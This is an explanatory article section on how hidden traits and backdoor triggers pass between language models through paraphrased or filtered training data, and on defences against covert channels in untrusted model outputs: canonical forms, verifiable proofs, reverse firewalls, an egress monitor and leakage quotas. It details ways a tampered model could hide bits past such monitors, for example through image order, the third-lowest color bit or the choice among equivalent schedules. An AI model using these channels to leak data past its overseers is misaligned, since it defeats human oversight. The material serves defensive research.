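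The original study was published in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers saw the simplicity of the traits, such as favorite animals, as a limitation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) has since shown that more complex abilities, and behaviors that appear only under certain conditions, can also pass at least partly through unrelated data.

### What rewriting does to a hidden trait

A model that paraphrases training data to remove hidden traits can introduce a trait itself. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) asked GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They told some copies of the model to love a particular animal and gave others no such instruction. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained fresh copies of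 GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each.

Students of the dolphin-loving paraphraser chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral one. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The original experiment with numbers had found a 48-point rise for owls, according to Gisler and colleagues.

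Reversing the meaning of the sentences made little difference. When a paraphraser with a preference for dolphins reworded insults about dolphins, the student models trained on its output still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. The trait must therefore have passed mainly through the wording, unless the filters missed subtle changes of meaning. No human reviewers systematically checked the paraphrases.

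A rewriter used to clean training data may remove the untrusted model's choice of words, but it replaces it with its own. If the rewriter and the student model come from the same original model, the student may pick up the rewriter's traits. A rewriter from an unrelated model would reduce this risk but probably not eliminate it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

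In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that deliberately planted traits still reached the student after another model had paraphrased every training example. Their attack works regardless of which model produces the data and which learns from it, so it can't depend only on shared weights. The texts' meaning may carry part of the trait, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that meaning. Gisler and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work by the same group, in which the filtered data still had associations with the trait.

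Developers sometimes put hidden marks in training data to detect or discourage unauthorized copying of their models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a mark based on an association between ideas became easier to detect after paraphrasing, probably because the paraphraser reinforced the association. Any treatment strong enough to hide the mark also ruined the reasoning that made the data worth copying. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), a paraphraser that replaces words and reorders sentences failed to remove changes that the developers had made to the structure and style of the reasoning.

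A hidden trait can also get through in amounts too small to notice in any one text. If each rewritten example retained 0.001 bits, a set of 10,000 examples could carry up to 10 bits, more than enough to identify one animal out of 500. In a single email, 0.001 bits would be harmless. A sanitizer for training data therefore has to meet a much stricter limit per text than one for individual replies.

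Whether a hidden behavior passes from teacher to student also depends on which teacher outputs the student is trained on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied a hidden trigger that makes a model refuse requests. The trigger passed weakly or not at all when the student was trained only on the teacher's finished text. It could pass substantially when training also used the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token, which a developer can withhold.

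Sometimes the teacher writes no text that could be rewritten. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own texts, and another model with a hidden preference only scored them. The student still picked up the preference from how that model ranked its texts.

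## Outputs that can be checked or put in a standard form

Rewriting prose leaves an uncertain amount of hidden information, because nobody can list all the texts that mean the same thing. But a firm often needs something simpler, such as a number or a completed form. It can then define in advance which outputs are equivalent and choose one, the *canonical form*, to represent each group. A trusted layer that replaces each output with its canonical form removes any information hidden in the choice among equivalent outputs, much as unique ciphertexts do for encryption.

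### From yes or no to free prose

The table lists six kinds of output, starting with those whose equivalents are easiest to define.

| Output | Canonical form | What the trusted layer does | Residual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | "Yes" or "no" | Discards everything else | 1 bit |
| Whole number from 0 to 100 | Plain digits | Rounds the number and prints it again | 6.7 bits |
| Record with three fields | Fixed field order and lists of allowed values | Discards extra fields and fills in any it can look up | 9 bits for 8, 4 and 16 allowed values |
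| Program code | Standard layout and names, no comments | Parses the code and prints it again | The choice of program, with no general limit |
| Formal proof of a given statement | "Proved" or "not proved" | Checks the proof and discards it | 1 bit |
| Free prose | None | Rewrites the text, or recomputes it with a trusted copy of the model | log₂ N bits for N possible meanings, if the rewriting is perfect |

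The limits in the first three rows hold whatever code the model uses, and the layer can often lower them. If the layer can check a yes-or-no answer, it can determine the right one and send that, which leaves the model no choice of answer.

The record could be a support ticket with 8 categories, 4 priorities and 16 departments, which allow 512 combinations, or 9 bits. If the firm's rules assign each category to a department, the layer itself can fill in the department, and only 5 bits remain. A field for comments would bring back all the problems of free prose.

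*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, restricts its most sensitive outputs to fixed schemas and lists of allowed values. It also pads messages and standardizes their timing. The paper doesn't claim that these measures eliminate hidden messages, because an agent can still convey information by choosing among legitimate outputs or deciding whether to send one.

Some fields contain values that nobody can recompute later, such as the temperature of a graphics processor. For these, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* relies on rules that limit how much of this data may leave a data centre. For example, a temperature in whole degrees between 20 and 83 has 64 possible values, so it can carry 6 bits.

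A formatter can standardize the layout of code, but the model can still hide about 2.3 bits in its choice among, say, five sorting methods. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always do the same thing, so code has no general canonical form. If the firm needs only the program's result, the layer can run the program in isolation and pass on just that, which may be a single number.

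A formal proof is easier to handle than code because a small program can check each step. If the layer then discards the proof, the recipient learns only that the statement is true, not which of possibly thousands of valid proofs the model chose.

Free prose has no standard form of its own. The recomputation that Rinberg and colleagues tested nearly provides one, though only for a firm that trusts the model's weights but not the server.

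### A schedule with 1,024 solutions

Suppose the firm asks the model to schedule tomorrow's customer calls, and 1,024 schedules are equally good. The choice among them carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so two schedules are enough to leak a four-digit PIN.

The firm could decide to always use the schedule that comes first alphabetically when written out as a list. This removes all 10 bits, but only if the trusted layer can find that schedule or verify that it has received it. That is easy if the 1,024 schedules differ only in which customer comes first in each of ten pairs, because the layer can put each pair in alphabetical order.

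If the good schedules follow no such pattern, the layer can still check quickly that a schedule meets every requirement. But to check that it comes first, the layer has to rule out all the earlier ones. A tampered model could submit the 482nd schedule as the first, and a layer that couldn't detect this would let all 10 bits through.

The layer can partly fix this by swapping two calls whenever that gives an equally good schedule that comes earlier in the ordering, and stopping when no such swap is left. If the 1,024 schedules lead to only 16 stopping points, at most 4 bits of hidden information remain.

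The layer could also remove all 10 bits by picking one of the 1,024 schedules at random, but it must be able to sample from the full set. If it asks the model for a complete list and can't tell whether anything is missing, a tampered model could divide the schedules into 64 groups of 16 and submit only one group. The layer's random pick would still reveal which group the model chose, leaking 6 bits. In general, a list of k schedules lets the model send up to 10 − log₂ k bits.

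A fixed value is easier to audit than a random one, but predictable values are sometimes dangerous. Computers begin many internet connections with a sequence number, and an outsider who can predict it may be able to hijack the connection. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore overwrites these numbers with random ones. The data centre's operator and its inspector don't trust each other's hardware, so they generate the random numbers together with a coin-flip protocol.

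### Proving that a solution is the canonical one

A layer that can't find the canonical solution itself may be able to get it with the untrusted model's help. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) study conversations in which a verifier with limited computing time questions an untrusted prover. Whatever the prover does, with high probability the verifier gets either the canonical solution or none. If the layer acts as the verifier and keeps the conversation private, the model can leak at most one bit, by choosing whether to fail.

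One example is matching up the nodes of two networks that have the same shape, when several matchings are possible. To show that a matching comes first in the ordering, the prover has to show that earlier choices fail, for instance that node 1 of the first network can't correspond to node 1 of the second. The verifier marks these two nodes, secretly picks one of the marked networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it is. The prover can tell the marked networks apart if their shapes differ. Otherwise it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

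*Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols for problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time. With these protocols, verifying the canonical solution takes much less time than finding a solution by the best known method.

Assigning customers to slots, one each, shows how checking can be easier than finding. Suppose Ann and Ben can each take a call at nine or ten, and both schedules are equally good. The layer breaks the tie with small penalties:

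| | Nine | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 |

Scheduling Ann at nine and Ben at ten gives a total penalty of 4, and swapping them gives 6. To prove that 4 is the lowest total, the model supplies a number for each customer and slot: 1 for Ann, 2 for Ben, 0 for nine and 1 for ten. In every cell of the table, the customer's number plus the slot's number is at most the penalty. Every schedule uses each customer and slot once, so no total can be lower than the sum of all four numbers, which is 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4. A schedule that reaches 4 can only use cells where the two numbers add up exactly to the penalty. This excludes Ann at ten, so the first schedule is the only one with a total of 4.

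With a hundred cells instead of four, the layer checks only a hundred sums, then discards the prices. If it draws each penalty at random from 1 to 10,000, the chance of a tie for the lowest total is at most 1%.

Harder scheduling problems, such as dividing calls of different lengths evenly among several employees, are *NP-complete*. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if any NP-complete problem had a canonical proof with a fixed number of rounds, a hierarchy of increasingly hard problem classes would collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists think is unlikely. If the number of rounds can grow with the problem, a prover can show that its solution comes first, but this may take vastly more computing power than finding any solution. For such problems, the firm may have to rely on swapping calls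 and accept the few bits that remain.

### Proofs that don't reveal the evidence

Sometimes the recipient doesn't trust the layer and wants a proof to check. If the layer forwards the model's own proof, the model's choice among the valid proofs could carry hidden information.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, including the evidence for it. For example, the layer could receive one of the 1,024 schedules and prove to an outsider that a schedule without overlapping calls exists, without revealing which one it received. The layer can also replace a formal proof with a zero-knowledge proof of the same statement, to hide which formal proof the model chose.

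This works if the layer writes the zero-knowledge proof with its own random numbers. But if the evidence is private, its owner may not want the layer to see it, and then the owner's computer has to write the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs need random numbers, and a tampered program can choose those numbers so that the proof carries a hidden payload.

*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls for Interactive Proof Systems* (Ganesh, Magri and Venturi, 2020) presents reverse firewalls for the case where Peggy wants to convince Vic of something but doesn't trust her own computer. The firewalls cover a large class of *Sigma protocols*, which are three-message proofs. Systems already in use can add such a firewall without changing their software.

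Schnorr's protocol, a standard Sigma protocol, shows how this works. This example again uses the powers of g = 2 modulo 23. Peggy has a secret exponent x = 3 and a public number h = gˣ = 8, and wants to prove that she knows x.

1. Her program picks a random r and sends a = gʳ.
2. Vic sends a random challenge c.
3. Her program sends z = r + cx, and Vic checks that gᶻ = a · hᶜ.

Vic learns nothing about x, because he could have made up such a conversation by choosing z and c first and then calculating a.

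Peggy's firewall picks its own random s, multiplies a by gˢ and later adds s to z. With r = 4, c = 2 and s = 5, her program sends 16, which the firewall changes to 16 · 9 = 6. The program then answers 4 + 2 · 3 = 10, which the firewall changes to 15, or 4 modulo 11. Vic calculates 2⁴ = 16 and 6 · 8² = 16, so he accepts. Whatever r the program chose, r + s is uniformly random, and only one answer passes Vic's check. The program could still signal something by answering wrongly, but the firewall can run the same check and stop the protocol if the answer fails.

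Many newer systems use *SNARKs*, proofs that consist of one message and stay short even for very long computations. *Malleable SNARKs and Their Applications*, by Chakraborty, Hofheinz and colleagues, presents the first reverse firewall for SNARKs. The firewall receives a statement x and a proof π, and produces a new proof π′ that it has either evidence for x or a valid proof of x. It can prove this because it has π, and nobody with limited computing power can tell π′ from a fresh proof.

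Proofs that depend on earlier proofs must eventually depend on real evidence. A visible counter could ensure this, but it would show how many firewalls had handled a proof. The researchers instead give each proof a tag, and each firewall hashes the previous tag with a new random number. The tag doesn't reveal the number of hashes, and nobody can create a long chain of tags without doing all the hashing.

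The method requires far more computing than running a proof checker, because it must prove that the checker ran correctly. The recipient also loses the explanation, so an engineer learns that a program is safe but not why.

The statement x passes through the firewall unchanged, so if the model can choose which of 1,024 true statements to prove, it can send 10 bits past even a perfect firewall. The firm can prevent this by choosing the statement before the model starts, which leaves only one bit, whether the model succeeded.

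### Fixing the random numbers in advance

Peggy could also do without a firewall if she fixed her random numbers before anyone tampered with her computer. *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a server that answers questions with a trained classifier and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that each answer is correct. A virus could gradually leak the classifier through the random numbers in these proofs.

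In their protocol, the server and its client each publish one message in advance that commits them to the random numbers they will use later. The server could do this while it trains the classifier. From then on, neither side can feasibly produce two different acceptable conversations about the same statement, so an observer who only reads the messages can detect any deviation. In the formal test, a tampered sender receives a random bit and tries to convey it, and the receiver must do no better than guessing except in conversations that the observer rejects.

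At least one side must be honest during the first step. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that otherwise no such protocol can exist, except for statements that the verifier could check without help. Their simplest version needs a new first step for every proof. Another version can reuse the first step but relies on fully homomorphic encryption, a slow method of computing on encrypted data. They define the guarantee for statements with only one possible piece of evidence, so a problem with 1,024 valid schedules would first need a rule for choosing one.

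### A measured zero and a proved limit

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* puts everything an AI agent sends, including pictures and sound, into a standard (canonical) form. Its canonicalizer deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and standardizes spacing and the order of fields. Later stages replace synonyms with a single word and standardize the use of contractions and of active or passive voice.

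Alfredo Metere, who developed the monitor, tested it with fifteen encoders that hide data in text, images and sound, each with a matching decoder. Metere estimated the mutual information between the hidden bits and the decoded ones. With every stage switched on, the estimate was zero for fourteen of the fifteen encoders. With the default settings, four of the text encoders delivered their whole payload, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

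The fifteenth encoder hid information by varying the average brightness of images. The monitor rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image in this channel. Removing the channel completely would require making every image equally bright.

This 3-bit limit is a stronger result than the fourteen measured zeros because it comes from counting the levels, so it holds for any code based on average brightness. Each zero applies only to the encoder and decoder tested, and a better pair might get more through. For example, the image filter removes payloads from the two lowest bits of each color value, but Metere acknowledges that an attacker who used the third-lowest bit would recover the entire payload.

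A tampered model can also hide information in the order of its images. Four images have 24 possible orders, which can carry 4.6 bits. The monitor sorts the images by a hash of their contents, and Metere considers the channel closed unless someone breaks the hash function. But the model can calculate the hashes too. Using the same search as the biased-ciphertext attack, it could vary the images slightly until they sorted into the order it wanted, which would take about 24 attempts. This search would be useless if the monitor put the images in a random order instead.

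Small samples can also hide a weak signal. In a test with 1,000 hidden bits, a decoder that is right 51% of the time looks the same as one that guesses. But it extracts about 0.0003 bits of information from each hidden bit, so it could recover a four-digit PIN from roughly 46,000 hidden bits. Metere ran 20 trials for each text encoder and did not benchmark the stage that rewrites text with a language model. Metere works for the company that makes the monitor, so an independent test with new encoders would be valuable.

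For pictures and sound with no canonical form, the monitor can check where a file came from. A trusted program, such as a chart generator, signs each file it creates, and the monitor passes signed files unchanged. The signature only shows which program made the file, so a chart's numbers can still contain a payload if the untrusted model supplied them.

### A quota on total leakage

Once a firm has a limit for each output, it can cap the total by limiting the number of outputs. If each output carries at most C bits, n outputs carry at most nC bits.

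Suppose the firm sends 1,000 support records a day at 9 bits each and wants to protect a 256-bit key. A recipient who receives L bits can increase the chance of guessing the key by a factor of at most 2ᴸ. To keep that chance below 2⁻¹²⁸, the firm must replace the key after every 14 records, which carry up to 126 bits. At 1,000 records a day, that means a new key about every 20 minutes.

The same quota is useless for a four-digit PIN, since two records are enough to give it away.

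The firm also has to decide when the records leave. If the model can choose which 14 of 1,000 time slots to use, its choice carries another 103 bits, nearly as much as the records themselves. To prevent this, the layer can send a record in every slot, using a standard blank one when the model has nothing to report. Even if the recipient can recognize the blank, it only raises the number of possible records from 512 to 513, which increases the capacity from 9 bits per record to 9.003.

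Metere's monitor also uses a quota, giving each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills over time. It delays or blocks suspicious messages when the budget runs out. However, an accomplice with 100 accounts would have 100 budgets. Rinberg and colleagues describe a similar danger in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of a model's weights. A quota therefore has to cover all destinations and servers together.

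The monitor also deducts from its budget based on visible signs, such as long strings of encoded data, which a well-hidden payload doesn't show. A safer quota would count every bit an output could carry, even if the output looks innocent.
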